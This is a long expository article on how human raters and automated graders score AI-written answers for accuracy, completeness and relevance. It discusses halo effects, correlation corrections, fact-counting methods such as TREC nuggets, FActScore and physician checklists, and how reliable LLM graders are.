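Few studies of answers have published all the figures needed for the test. For the radiologists who scored chest X-ray reports, the average correlation between radiologists was 0.52 for accuracy and 0.56 for completeness. They would pass the test if one radiologist's accuracy and completeness scores typically correlated at less than about 0.5. The Vanderbilt doctors' correlation of 0.4 between accuracy and completeness can't show whether they pass either, because only one doctor scored each answer in the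 main set.

### Why a raw correlation misleads

Random errors in scores make correlations lower. If Anna often misses errors and Ben often misses gaps, their accuracy and completeness scores will look only loosely related even if the two qualities always go together. Charles Spearman published a correction in 1904, which Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, gives as

$$\text{corrected correlation} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}$$

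Here $r_{xy}$ is the observed correlation, and $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities of the two sets of scores. With an observed correlation of 0.4 and reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the result is 0.4 / √(0.6 × 0.5) = 0.73. Scores that look fairly independent may therefore reflect two closely related qualities.

Correcting for unreliable measurement can change a conclusion. Revelle and Condon (2014), in *Reliability*, recount that Spearman found a correlation of 0.52 between brothers for both mental and physical characteristics. After the correction, the mental correlation rose to 0.81.

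Revelle and Condon also show what the formula assumes. Each score is a true value plus an error. If the errors are unrelated to the true values, the covariance of two sets of scores (how far they rise and fall together) is

$$\operatorname{cov}(x,y) = \operatorname{cov}(\text{true}_x,\text{true}_y) + \operatorname{cov}(\text{error}_x,\text{error}_y)$$

Spearman's correction for unreliability works only if a rater's errors on accuracy and completeness are uncorrelated. A halo effect breaks that assumption because it pushes the rater's scores on both dimensions in the same direction. Unreliability then lowers the observed correlation while the halo effect raises it, and the formula corrects only for the unreliability.

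Correcting for unreliability can produce an impossible result, as the invented figures show. The correlation between two similar raters on one dimension estimates one rater's reliability, so the reliabilities in the "failure" column are 0.45 and 0.40. Correcting Anna's 0.75 gives 0.75 / √(0.45 × 0.40) = 1.77, which is impossible for a correlation. Schumacker explains that a result above 1 means the errors aren't random, and advises reporting it as 1. In a study of raters, it would be more useful to report the impossible figure as well, since it is a warning of halo.

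A better starting point is the correlation between Anna's accuracy scores and Ben's completeness scores, because the two raters form their impressions separately. After correction, this correlation is 0.46 in the "pass" column and 0.90 in the "failure" column. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* similarly extends the Campbell-Fiske test, using a statistical model to estimate correlations without measurement error. That model needs several measures of each trait, but most forms for rating answers have one scale per dimension.

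Even the 0.90 has more than one possible explanation. Both raters may have responded to the same irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone. Accuracy and completeness may also really depend on each other, since an answer that gives a false explanation may also omit the true one. The choice of answers can also raise the correlation. If half came from a strong chatbot and half from a weak one, the strong one's answers would probably be both more accurate and more complete, so the scores would correlate even without a halo effect. Researchers can reduce this problem by calculating the correlation separately for each chatbot.

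These complications make published correlations hard to interpret. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) covers human scores for six kinds of generated text and reports that most pairs of criteria correlated below 0.5. Thoroughness and correctness of image captions correlated at 0.41, and fluency and adequacy of translations at 0.69. Correcting the caption correlation for measurement error would raise it to 0.46 if both scores had a reliability of 0.9, but to 0.82 if both had a reliability of 0.5.

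*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), a paper on the history of language technology, takes correlated scores for adequacy and fluency as a sign that people have difficulty separating the two. That may well be true, but the scores could also be correlated because a badly garbled translation usually loses some of its meaning.

### Changing one feature and watching the other scores

An experiment can tell a halo effect from real dependence between the dimensions. Researchers change one feature of an answer and see whether raters also change scores that the feature shouldn't affect.

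Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked paid online workers to say whether language models' responses contained each of ten kinds of error. The requests were for summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions. The researchers also included some responses that the same model had written for a different request, much like the answer about semolina to the question about pasta in the mountains. They explicitly instructed workers to fail a correct but irrelevant response on relevance and pass it on factual accuracy.

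The workers marked the misplaced responses as irrelevant and didn't find them more repetitive. But they also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that the workers formed a quick opinion of the whole response and let it influence their judgments of specific faults. Some workers may instead have taken "factually incorrect" to mean "the wrong answer", despite the instructions. That wouldn't easily explain the extra reports of self-contradiction, so a halo effect seems more likely.

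In a second experiment, the researchers prompted the models to respond either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. The workers didn't see these instructions. Because changing the tone might also change the number of real errors, the researchers carefully checked a subset of the responses themselves.

| Instruction to the model | Responses with factual errors, according to the workers | According to the researchers | Workers' rate as a share of the researchers' |
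|---|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The assertive responses contained factual errors about twice as often as the cautious ones, but the workers reported errors in them less than a third as often. The assertive responses were the least accurate, but they would appear to be the most accurate from the workers' figures alone.

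Lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because an assertive tone also led the workers to miss repetition, and noticing the same item twice in a list doesn't require looking anything up. The workers found repetition in 1.2% of the assertive responses, while the researchers found it in 10.5%.

Tone made no significant difference, however, to the workers' judgements of relevance, formatting or self-contradiction. An assertive style therefore seems to have made them less suspicious of particular faults without improving their opinion of every aspect.

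The experiment has some weaknesses. The researchers testing the idea also supplied the "right" error rates, and they acknowledge that their ratings weren't strictly unbiased. The cautious responses were also shorter, with fewer facts to get wrong, and the models refused to respond much more often when told to be cautious (24% of the time, against 3.5% with no instruction), though the conclusions were much the same with and without the refusals. The researchers also used the most common verdict among four workers for each response, so an error that only one worker noticed was not counted. This helps to explain why the workers' error rates were low overall, but not why the gap grew with assertiveness.

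A halo effect caused by tone is especially hard to detect from scores because every rater reads the same confident sentences. If two raters both trust those sentences, they will agree on accuracy, and their accuracy scores may even pass Campbell and Fiske's test.

The evidence on length is weaker because Hosking and colleagues didn't vary it independently. Longer responses got higher overall scores until they became repetitive. The workers reported more factual errors in both short and long responses than in those of medium length. Long responses may have had more reported errors because they contain more statements, but that doesn't explain the result for short ones. Workers may have trusted short responses less, or the models that wrote them may have been worse.

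### Which aspects predict an overall preference

Researchers can also study how people combine dimensions by checking which ones predict their overall choices. In the justifications that Xu and colleagues compared, ease of understanding was the most common decisive reason for both experts and non-experts. Completeness was decisive in 12 of the experts' 50 justifications and six of the non-experts' 50, while non-experts more often gave weight to conciseness and specific detail. These justifications may miss some influences, because people don't always know why they prefer an answer and are unlikely to write that they chose one because it sounded confident.

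Hosking and colleagues had one group of workers mark errors and a different group give overall scores from 1 to 5, so that they did not have to rely on the reasons raters gave for their scores. They then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most, and factual errors had a much smaller effect.

This small effect could mean that people care little about factual errors or that they don't notice them. The workers who marked errors missed most of those the researchers found in the later experiment. Records this poor would predict overall scores badly even if factual errors mattered a great deal to people.

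*LFQA-HP-1M* used a statistical model to predict which answer people had preferred in each of about 5,000 pairs of long answers. Coherence had the largest weight in the model (0.59), followed by completeness (0.41), while factual accuracy had a weight of only 0.05. The weight for relevance was negative (−0.31), which taken literally would mean that people preferred less relevant answers.

Raters probably don't keep the three dimensions apart. The paper suggests that long-winded answers may have scored well for relevance but still lost. Or, because relevant answers also tend to be coherent and complete, the weights for those two aspects may include the effect of relevance, leaving relevance itself with an odd weight. Using these weights to calculate an overall score would reward padding.

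These results are also only indirect evidence about raters. Automated tools scored all nine aspects, and about 70% of the preferences came from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where voters may not have read both answers carefully. The model predicted 68% of the choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

The three studies suggest that readers prefer answers that are clear and seem complete. They don't show that accuracy is unimportant to readers, because a false answer can easily win if readers don't know it is false.

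### One overall judgement or several scores

The strongest practical argument for a single judgement is speed. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, hired five experts, four of them with doctorates, to compare long reports that AI research systems had written in response to scientific questions. Reading and ranking three reports took 45 to 50 minutes. When the experts also scored each report's relevance, completeness and citations before ranking, the task took 90 minutes. Part of the extra time went to checking five to eight important claims in each report against the sources cited.

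Overall judgements can also include things that readers value but a form leaves out. None of the three dimensions covers ease of understanding or coherence, yet these came first in two of the studies of preferences. But overall scores also include reactions that users might not endorse. In the experiments by Hosking and colleagues, overall quality correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. The direction of cause is uncertain, because good answers may sound more assertive, but the responses written under the "be cautious" instruction got the lowest overall scores despite having the fewest factual errors. Those scores would be a poor guide for a user who wants a correct answer.

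A third argument for an overall rating is that a person can weigh faults sensibly. Suppose an answer correctly explains why food is cooking slowly and recommends a pressure cooker, but tells the cook to force the lid open at full pressure. It might get 2 for accuracy and 5 for both completeness and relevance. Those scores average 4, but a sensible rater would give the answer 1 overall.

However, people weigh faults differently. Hwang and colleagues compared each expert's rankings with that expert's separate scores. One expert's rankings followed relevance and completeness most closely, while another expert gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims. Two experts working on the same pair of reports made the same choice only 55% of the time, counting a tie as a third option. The Hannover doctors agreed far more on which answer was better than on whether an answer contained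 an error, but the answers they compared were much further apart in quality.

Separate scores make it possible to choose the weights later. The pasta answer with the false figure scored 3 for accuracy and 5 for completeness, and the partial answer scored 5 and 3. Both scored 5 for relevance. Counting accuracy double puts the partial answer ahead by 4.5 to 4.0, which suits the guidebook writer, while counting completeness double reverses the result, which suits the hungry climber. If a halo effect leads the rater to give both answers a 4 for everything, they tie whatever the weights.

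The case for separate scores therefore depends on whether they contain information that an overall judgement lacks. Hwang and colleagues provide some evidence that they do. The researchers had a language model score the reports on each dimension. They then used a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties to compare the model's scores with the experts' overall rankings and with the experts' scores for the same dimension.

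| Language model's scores for | Questions the experts chose | Experts' overall ranking | Experts' scores for the same dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | From an existing list | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Completeness | Their own | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Relevance | From an existing list | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Relevance | Their own | −0.02 | 0.23 |

The language model's completeness scores were clearly related to the experts' completeness scores but almost unrelated to the overall rankings. If the experts had merely turned their overall opinion into a completeness score, the model's scores should have matched both about equally well, so the experts must have been responding to something more specific than general quality. But the evidence comes from only 135 pairs of reports and five experts, and the relation between the two sets of completeness scores was weak in three of the four rows.

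The same table shows why an overall ranking is a poor way to diagnose faults. *First Tragedy, then Parse* objects to single scales because an answer that is worse in some respects can still score higher if it is better in others.

Overall rankings work better for comparing whole systems. In the main comparison of six systems, the language model's average scores correlated with the experts' preferences at a tau of 0.40, compared with 0.25 for individual reports. The system-level tau rose to 0.70 without Elicit, a research tool whose reports the experts ranked lower than the model did. Hwang and colleagues had converted all reports to one format and suspect this may have made Elicit's reports less attractive. If so, the experts' overall judgements partly reflected the reformatting.

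Hwang and colleagues recommend overall preferences for ranking systems and separate human scores for anything more detailed. This is sensible, though a preference ranking may favour systems that sound confident. For medical advice or voting information, where a missing warning and a false statement need different corrections, separate scores seem worth the additional 40 minutes or so.

### Separate passes and separate raters

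Collecting judgements separately can help if raters let one influence another. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a contest for systems that turn structured data into sentences. The organisers had workers judge quality with the original data in front of them and, in a separate task, judge how natural the sentences sounded without seeing the data. Workers rating naturalness therefore couldn't mark a fluent sentence down for getting a fact wrong.

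Something similar could work for answers. A rater who checks the facts about semolina without seeing the question about pasta has no reason to think the answer is bad, so hiding the question should prevent the mistake that the online workers made with misplaced responses. But some statements are true or false only in context. A rater can't check "It takes longer" without knowing what "it" is and what it is being compared with. Raters also need the question to judge relevance and completeness.

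Using a different rater for each dimension separates the scores further, because one rater's irritation at a false figure can't affect another's completeness score. But the second rater may notice the false figure too, and both may be impressed by the same assertive tone, so this method doesn't remove halo effects that raters share. It also multiplies the reading time, which matters when three reports take most of an hour.

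The order of the questions may also matter. Hosking and colleagues collected overall scores from workers who had just checked for errors and from others who had not. In almost every case, the error reports correlated more strongly with the first group's overall scores. They concluded that the checklist had primed that group to think about those errors. This is plausible, but the first group had also written the error reports, so each worker's general impression could have influenced both, which would also raise the correlations. Either way, a team that wants an unprompted overall judgement should ask for it before the separate scores, or ask other people.

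Neither of these studies randomly assigned raters to score accuracy, completeness and relevance together or separately, so the size of the benefit of separate scoring is unknown. To show a benefit, separate scoring would need to lower the correlation between dimensions without reducing agreement between raters on each dimension. A lower correlation alone wouldn't be enough, because tired or confused raters also produce low correlations when their scores are partly random.

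A small experiment with altered answers would be more informative. Half the raters could get the good pasta answer and half the version that says water boils at 60 °C, with instructions that a false figure lowers only accuracy. If the second group gave lower completeness scores, the difference would show how much the false figure had affected them. The team could also test whether accuracy scores change when an answer is padded, or when it is rewritten in a more confident tone with every fact unchanged. It could then repeat the experiment with a separate pass for each dimension and see whether the differences shrank.

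## Counting facts instead of giving scores

A rater who must choose one number for an answer's accuracy can easily let a general impression decide it. Evaluators can instead ask for many small yes-or-no decisions and calculate the scores from them. Each dimension then becomes a share:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{true claims}}{\text{all claims}} \qquad \text{relevance} = \frac{\text{claims that bear on the question}}{\text{all claims}} \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\text{required facts present}}{\text{all required facts}}$$

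Suppose an answer about cooking in the mountains makes ten claims. Nine are true, and eight are relevant to the question. The evaluators have listed twelve facts that a full answer should contain, and the answer contains six of them. It scores 0.9 for accuracy, 0.8 for relevance and 0.5 for completeness. Anyone who doubts the 0.9 can ask which claim was judged false, which they couldn't learn from a rater's score of 4 out of 5.

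To rank answers, evaluators often combine accuracy $A$ and completeness $C$ in an F-score, a weighted average that stays close to the lower of the two:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,A\,C}{\beta^2 A + C}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how many times as important completeness is as accuracy. With equal weight ($\beta = 1$), the answer scores (2 × 0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64. With $\beta = 3$, it scores (10 × 0.9 × 0.5) / (9 × 0.9 + 0.5) = 0.52. Neither score includes relevance.

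The weight can determine which answer scores higher. Suppose a second, longer answer contains twenty claims, only twelve of them true, but covers eight of the twelve required facts.

| | Accuracy | Completeness | F, β = 0.5 | F, β = 1 | F, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter answer | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Longer answer | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The two answers score almost the same with equal weight, but the longer one scores much higher with $\beta = 3$, even though two in five of its claims are false.

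### Nuggets at TREC

The TREC organisers needed a way to mark answers to questions such as "Who is Christopher Reeve?", which have no single right answer. Voorhees's *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* describes a pilot with 25 questions and eight sets of answers. Assessors first scored each answer from 0 to 10 for content and for organisation. They interpreted "organisation" differently from one another, and their scores for it seemed to follow their content scores closely, which is consistent with a halo effect.

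The assessors then tried counting facts. Each assessor listed nuggets, which are facts they could judge as either present in an answer or absent, and marked the vital ones. They made the lists after seeing every system's answers, so they could include good facts that nobody had foreseen. For Reeve, an assessor listed six nuggets, of which three were vital: the acting career, the accident and the treatment. One system's answer mentioned the acting career and the accident, so its completeness was 2/3. It also mentioned Reeve's campaigning, but that nugget wasn't vital and didn't count towards completeness.

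Voorhees couldn't use the share of an answer's facts that were on the list, because assessors in an earlier trial had found it unworkable to count every fact in an answer. The pilot used length instead. Each matched nugget, vital or not, earned an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces. An answer within its allowance got a precision of 1, and a longer one got

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{allowance}}{\text{length}}$$

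The Reeve answer matched three nuggets, so it could use 300 characters. It used fewer than 200, so it kept full marks for precision, even though one of its fragments was the meaningless phrase "the name attraction".

This kind of precision does not measure whether an answer is true. If the nuggets are the four items on the earlier pasta checklist, the good pasta answer has an allowance of 400 characters and uses about 120. Adding the two sentences about semolina brings it to about 210, which is still within the allowance and doesn't lower its precision. The answer with the false boiling point would also get a perfect score. TREC's F-score therefore combines completeness with a rough penalty for padding, while the F-score in the table above combines completeness with accuracy.

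The pilot weighted completeness with $\beta = 5$, a value Voorhees called arbitrary. With that value and one set of assessors' judgements, a system whose answers averaged 936 characters ranked first, and one whose answers averaged 165 characters ranked fourth. The system with the shorter answers ranked first when completeness counted for less.

The rankings depended much less on who did the judging. Two assessors judged each question, and only two systems with very similar scores changed places. In the later contest, which used $\beta = 3$, some teams submitted identical answers twice, providing an unplanned test of consistency. Voorhees reports in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* that assessors scored up to 12 of the 64 questions differently between two identical submissions, but the submissions' average scores never differed by more than 0.012.

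### Atomic claims in FActScore and ICAT

Counting every claim became more practical once language models could split a text into claims. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) asked three models, all since replaced, for biographies of 183 people. One of them, InstructGPT, also split each biography into a draft list of atomic claims (short statements with one piece of information each), which annotators corrected. A second group looked up every claim in Wikipedia. The biographies averaged 26 to 41 claims, depending on the model, and each cost about $4 to check.

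Checking whole sentences would have taken less work, but a sentence is often only partly right. In ChatGPT's biographies, 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. Two annotators who checked the same claims agreed on 88% to 96% of them, a range that is not corrected for chance agreement.

A model's FActScore is the average share of its claims that the source supports. The score does not measure completeness, so a model can raise it by writing less. Refusals don't lower the score either. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the number of claims and the refusal rate alongside the score.

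Relevance does affect the score, though. Annotators could label a claim irrelevant instead of checking it, but those claims still counted toward the total. The search-based system PerplexityAI scored 71.5%, but without its irrelevant claims it would have scored about 85%. Some of these claims had nothing to do with the person, and others depended on an earlier statement that was false.

"Unsupported" also covers more than "false". When the researchers examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims, seven had failed because they gave details that the relevant Wikipedia pages didn't mention, such as an actor's gifts to charity. Annotators had mislabeled another three.

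In *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, Samarinas, Krubner and colleagues (2025) object that a one-sided answer can get a perfect FActScore. For example, an answer about whether coffee is good for health could describe only the benefits, and every claim could be true. Their method, ICAT, adds a list of aspects that an answer should address. An aspect counts as covered only if a true claim addresses it, so an invented risk of coffee doesn't count as covering its risks. ICAT then calculates an F-score from the share of claims that are true and the share of aspects that are covered.

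Aspects are broader than nuggets, so the list is shorter but the count is less precise. One true sentence about sleep could get as much credit for covering "health risks" as a careful paragraph. ICAT's accuracy figures also look too low. All four models tested scored between 0.33 and 0.38, probably because a claim passed only if the program found a short passage that supported it.

### Checklists written by physicians

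OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) has 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own checklist of criteria. Physicians wrote these and gave each one between −10 and +10 points. The criteria are grouped into axes, which include accuracy, completeness, communication quality and context awareness, but there is no separate axis for relevance.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used these checklists to audit the AI summaries that appear above Google's search results. The researchers collected 3,474 usable summaries and had GPT-4.1 grade them against 41,180 criteria, with a median of 12 per question. About 30% of the criteria described content an answer should avoid. For example, one criterion adds 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and another subtracts 8 for advising a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one.

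The summaries earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% of those for completeness. A summary that never mentions antibiotics misses those 7 points without containing anything false. Omissions can therefore lower an accuracy score built from such criteria, so the 54.2% is not the share of statements that were true. Agnoli and colleagues also checked whether the cited pages supported the summaries' statements, and found no relation between this support and accuracy.

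Points let physicians treat a dangerous error as worse than a slip, but correct facts can still offset the dangerous error in the total. An answer that earns 18 of 20 possible points but also recommends the double dose of warfarin ends up with 10, or 50%, the same score as a harmless answer that covers half the material. It is safer to report dangerous errors separately, as Agnoli and colleagues did. Among summaries whose checklist named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% contained one.

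Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each of the 2,500 Chinese medical cases in *ClinConsensus* 30 yes-or-no criteria, because most cases in a pilot had needed between 28 and 32. They weighted the criteria equally, and they acknowledge that equal weights don't capture how severe an error is.

They also had physicians answer 285 of the cases and other physicians grade the answers. On average, these answers met only 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. Eleven language models met between 40% and 52%, but their answers were graded differently, so the comparison is not strict. The physicians' scores were probably low because the checklists include a lot that a competent doctor wouldn't bother to write down, though the physicians may instead have missed important points. A low percentage on a long checklist therefore doesn't by itself make an answer inadequate.

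Zheng and colleagues took the doctors' average as a threshold. An answer that meets $s$ criteria gets no credit below ten and then

$$\text{credit} = \frac{s-9}{21}$$

The rule was meant to prevent thin answers from being credited for scattered correct points, but it also favours erratic systems. A model that meets 14 criteria on every case averages 24%, while one that alternates between 4 and 24 criteria averages 36%, even though it meets the same number overall and half of its answers are very poor.

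### Whether smaller units raise agreement

The strongest evidence that raters agree more when they judge small pieces separately comes from summaries. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of rating whether 120 long summaries were faithful to their sources. Three raters either scored the whole summary or gave a yes or no to each clause, and the researchers averaged the clause verdicts. On a 100-point scale, the typical spread between raters (the standard deviation) was lower with clause verdicts, falling from 18.5 to 6.8 for stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for biomedical articles.

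Some of that fall may have other causes. For the stories, the whole-summary scores came from an earlier project with different raters. Averages also vary less than single scores, and two raters who reject different clauses can still reach the same total.

The benefit may not extend beyond accuracy. In *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians rated 300 answers to patients' questions, some written by doctors and some by two language models. They rated answers both as a whole and sentence by sentence, with three physicians per answer.

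| Agreement between physicians (Randolph's kappa) | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

The ranges reflect two ways of combining the sentence ratings. Agreement on correctness rose, but agreement on relevance fell by more than half. The physicians disagreed about whether a sentence helped to answer the question, even though they could see the rest of the answer. Missing warnings were hard to judge either way, since there was no sentence to mark.

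Randolph's kappa calculates chance agreement from the number of categories, so it doesn't fall when nearly every verdict is the same. The physicians judged almost every sentence correct, which makes a kappa of 0.90 easier to reach. The test is worth repeating with answers that contain more errors.

Judging sentence by sentence also raised the doctors' average for correctness, from 0.78 when raters judged whole answers to 0.99. The doctors' answers were the shortest, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters had mistaken length for substance. If so, judgments of completeness affected the scores for accuracy, which scoring the two separately is supposed to prevent.

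Counting takes longer than scoring. The physicians needed about 460 seconds per answer to rate up to six sentences individually, and 240 to rate the answer as a whole. Rating only three sentences took about as long as rating the whole answer, and the results still correlated above 0.8 with the full ratings. Krishna and colleagues found that rating half the clauses gave nearly the same ranking of summaries, though with 30% to 40% more spread between raters. The sample should be random, because Min and colleagues found more errors towards the end of a biography than at the beginning.

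A list of required points seems to help raters agree on completeness. In the ICAT study, three online workers per answer marked which listed aspects it covered and reached a kappa of 0.83. The online workers who decided for themselves whether an answer was missing anything reached 0.33. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the list may not explain the whole gap.

People must also agree that the list is right. For *ConRub-Med* (2026), two medical experts checked whether each of 272 criteria was medically valid. They agreed on 99.3% of the criteria, but kappa was only 0.496, mainly because nearly every criterion passed.

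### How to split an answer into claims

The pasta answer with the false figure contains roughly six claims: pressure falls with height, water boils at a lower temperature, it boils at 60 °C at 3,000 metres, pasta cooks more slowly, longer boiling helps, and a pressure cooker helps. Five are true, so accuracy is 0.83. Another rater might judge the facts the same way but count the first two statements as one claim and the two remedies as another. That gives three true claims out of four, or 0.75.

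Padding an answer with true claims raises its accuracy. If the two sentences about semolina add three true claims, accuracy rises from 5/6 to 8/9, or 0.89, even though the answer still gives the wrong temperature. Relevance falls from 1 to 0.67, so an evaluator who counts both will notice the padding instead of rewarding it, as reporting accuracy alone would do.

Splitting a sentence into claims can also hide an error. An example is "Mountain air contains less oxygen, so water boils at a lower temperature." A given volume of mountain air does contain less oxygen, and water does boil at a lower temperature there, so the sentence scores 2 out of 2 even though the first fact doesn't explain the second. Raters can catch this error by listing the causal link as a separate claim. Bologna and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk with errors that arise between sentences, for example in dosages.

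An answer can fail several checklist items because of one fault. The 14 clinicians who worked on *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) followed a rule that no medical claim should count twice within a case. If one criterion implied or caused another, they merged the two or split them so that a grader could judge each independently. They also matched the wording of the criteria to the strength of the evidence, distinguishing "suggestive of" from "diagnostic of", so that an overconfident answer wouldn't pass.

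### Which claims matter

FActScore gives every claim the same weight, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, does the same. An answer with five true claims and one error gets 0.83, whether the error is a wrong boiling point or advice to force open a pressure cooker at full pressure. Krishna and colleagues considered unequal weights but pointed out that importance varies between subjects and between readers.

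Choosing the required facts involves the same judgement. In the example at the start, the answer contained six of the twelve required facts. If the evaluators had marked four of the missing facts as optional, completeness would have been six out of eight, or 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the equally weighted F-score would have risen from 0.64 to 0.82.

True claims can be misleading when taken together, even if the checklist looks reasonable. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England. It correctly explains that she lost her place in the line of succession and that her half-brother became king, but not how she regained her place and came to the throne. A checklist with items for parents, reign and siblings wouldn't reveal the gap. A rater has to read the whole biography to notice that the story doesn't make sense.

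### When the list comes from one reference answer

The quickest way to get a list of required facts is to take them from a single reference answer. *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* shows how badly this can fail. One question was what happens when people clear trees from land, and the answer was soil erosion. The reference explanation was that roots are part of a plant, that roots inhibit erosion, and that removing an inhibitor lets a process happen. A model's explanation was that tree roots reduce erosion, so erosion increases as people cut down trees. This explanation was good, but automatic scoring gave it zero for both relevance and completeness because it shared no fact with the reference.

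Science teachers then rated 126,000 facts for relevance and found about four times as many relevant facts as the references contained. Even with these ratings added, automatic scoring gave lower scores than a manual check of 50 questions. For one system, relevance was 53% by automatic scoring and 82% by the manual check.

The errors also distorted comparisons between systems. Automatic scoring rated 21% of one system's explanations as complete and 10% of another's, but the manual check found that 44% were complete for both.

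Collecting more relevance ratings wouldn't fully solve the problem, partly because the teachers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.46). Most disagreements were by one step on a four-point scale, often because some teachers wanted fuller explanations than others. Evaluators can reduce the problem by writing items that allow for alternatives. For example, an answer can satisfy "Gives a remedy that works" by suggesting either longer boiling or a pressure cooker.

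### Automated graders and the work left for people

Having physicians judge 41,180 criteria for every new system is too expensive, so most counting is now automatic. Automatic counts match human judgement better on some dimensions than on others.

A program can estimate a model's overall accuracy well while misjudging individual claims. The best versions of Min and colleagues' program estimated each model's FActScore to within two percentage points of the human figure. ChatGPT checked individual claims more accurately than a weaker model combined with a second method, but it mostly erred by accepting unsupported claims, which made some totals too high. The weaker combination made more errors, but they went in both directions and largely cancelled out. Such a program is suitable for comparing models but not for identifying which sentences are unreliable.

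In *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* ("Can we trust the judges?", 2025), Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues tested graders on answers with planted errors. They made four increasingly inaccurate versions of each of 100 correct answers, for example by changing the date of the American Declaration of Independence from July to August and, in a later version, replacing British rule with Spanish rule. A tool that compared claims one by one tracked the loss of accuracy better than language models that judged the whole answer.

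Bologna and colleagues found that GPT-4o, since replaced by newer models, agreed with physicians on correctness and relevance about as well as the physicians agreed with one another. Agreement was lower on whether an answer communicated the risks. Telling the model to judge sentence by sentence didn't consistently help.

The HealthBench criteria gave a similar result. Agnoli and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's decisions with physicians' on 3,000 examples, using the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Agreement between the model and physicians was 0.707, compared with 0.681 among the physicians themselves. This is good enough to justify using the grader, but it also means that physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, so a better grader might not score much higher.

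Automatic scores for completeness vary more in how well they match human scores. The correlation between ICAT's coverage scores and human annotators' scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.62. The lowest figures came from the version that relied most on existing human judgements. It assumed that a claim covered the same aspects as the document supporting it, but a long document can cover aspects that the claim does not. Versions in which a language model matched claims with aspects directly correlated better with human scores, and it made little difference whether people or a model had written the list of aspects.

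Relevance is hard to automate because a program needs some way to decide what an answer is about. In *SCORE*, Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write five questions that an answer would suit, then measured how similar these were to the real question. They also hid key terms, since an answer can look relevant just by repeating words from the question. One drawback is that an omission can lower the relevance score. The partial pasta answer, for example, would probably produce questions about why pasta cooks slowly but none about what a cook can do.

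Automated graders shift much of the human work to an earlier stage. Of the 14 clinicians who worked on the evidence-traceable benchmark, two set the scope, seven wrote criteria, three checked the evidence and two settled disputes. Clinicians still decide which facts a patient needs and how serious each error would be.

People also need to read some of the answers in full. A grader that receives one criterion at a time will check whether an answer mentions the pressure cooker, the longer boiling and the lower boiling point, but it will miss an instruction to force the lid open unless someone wrote a criterion for it.
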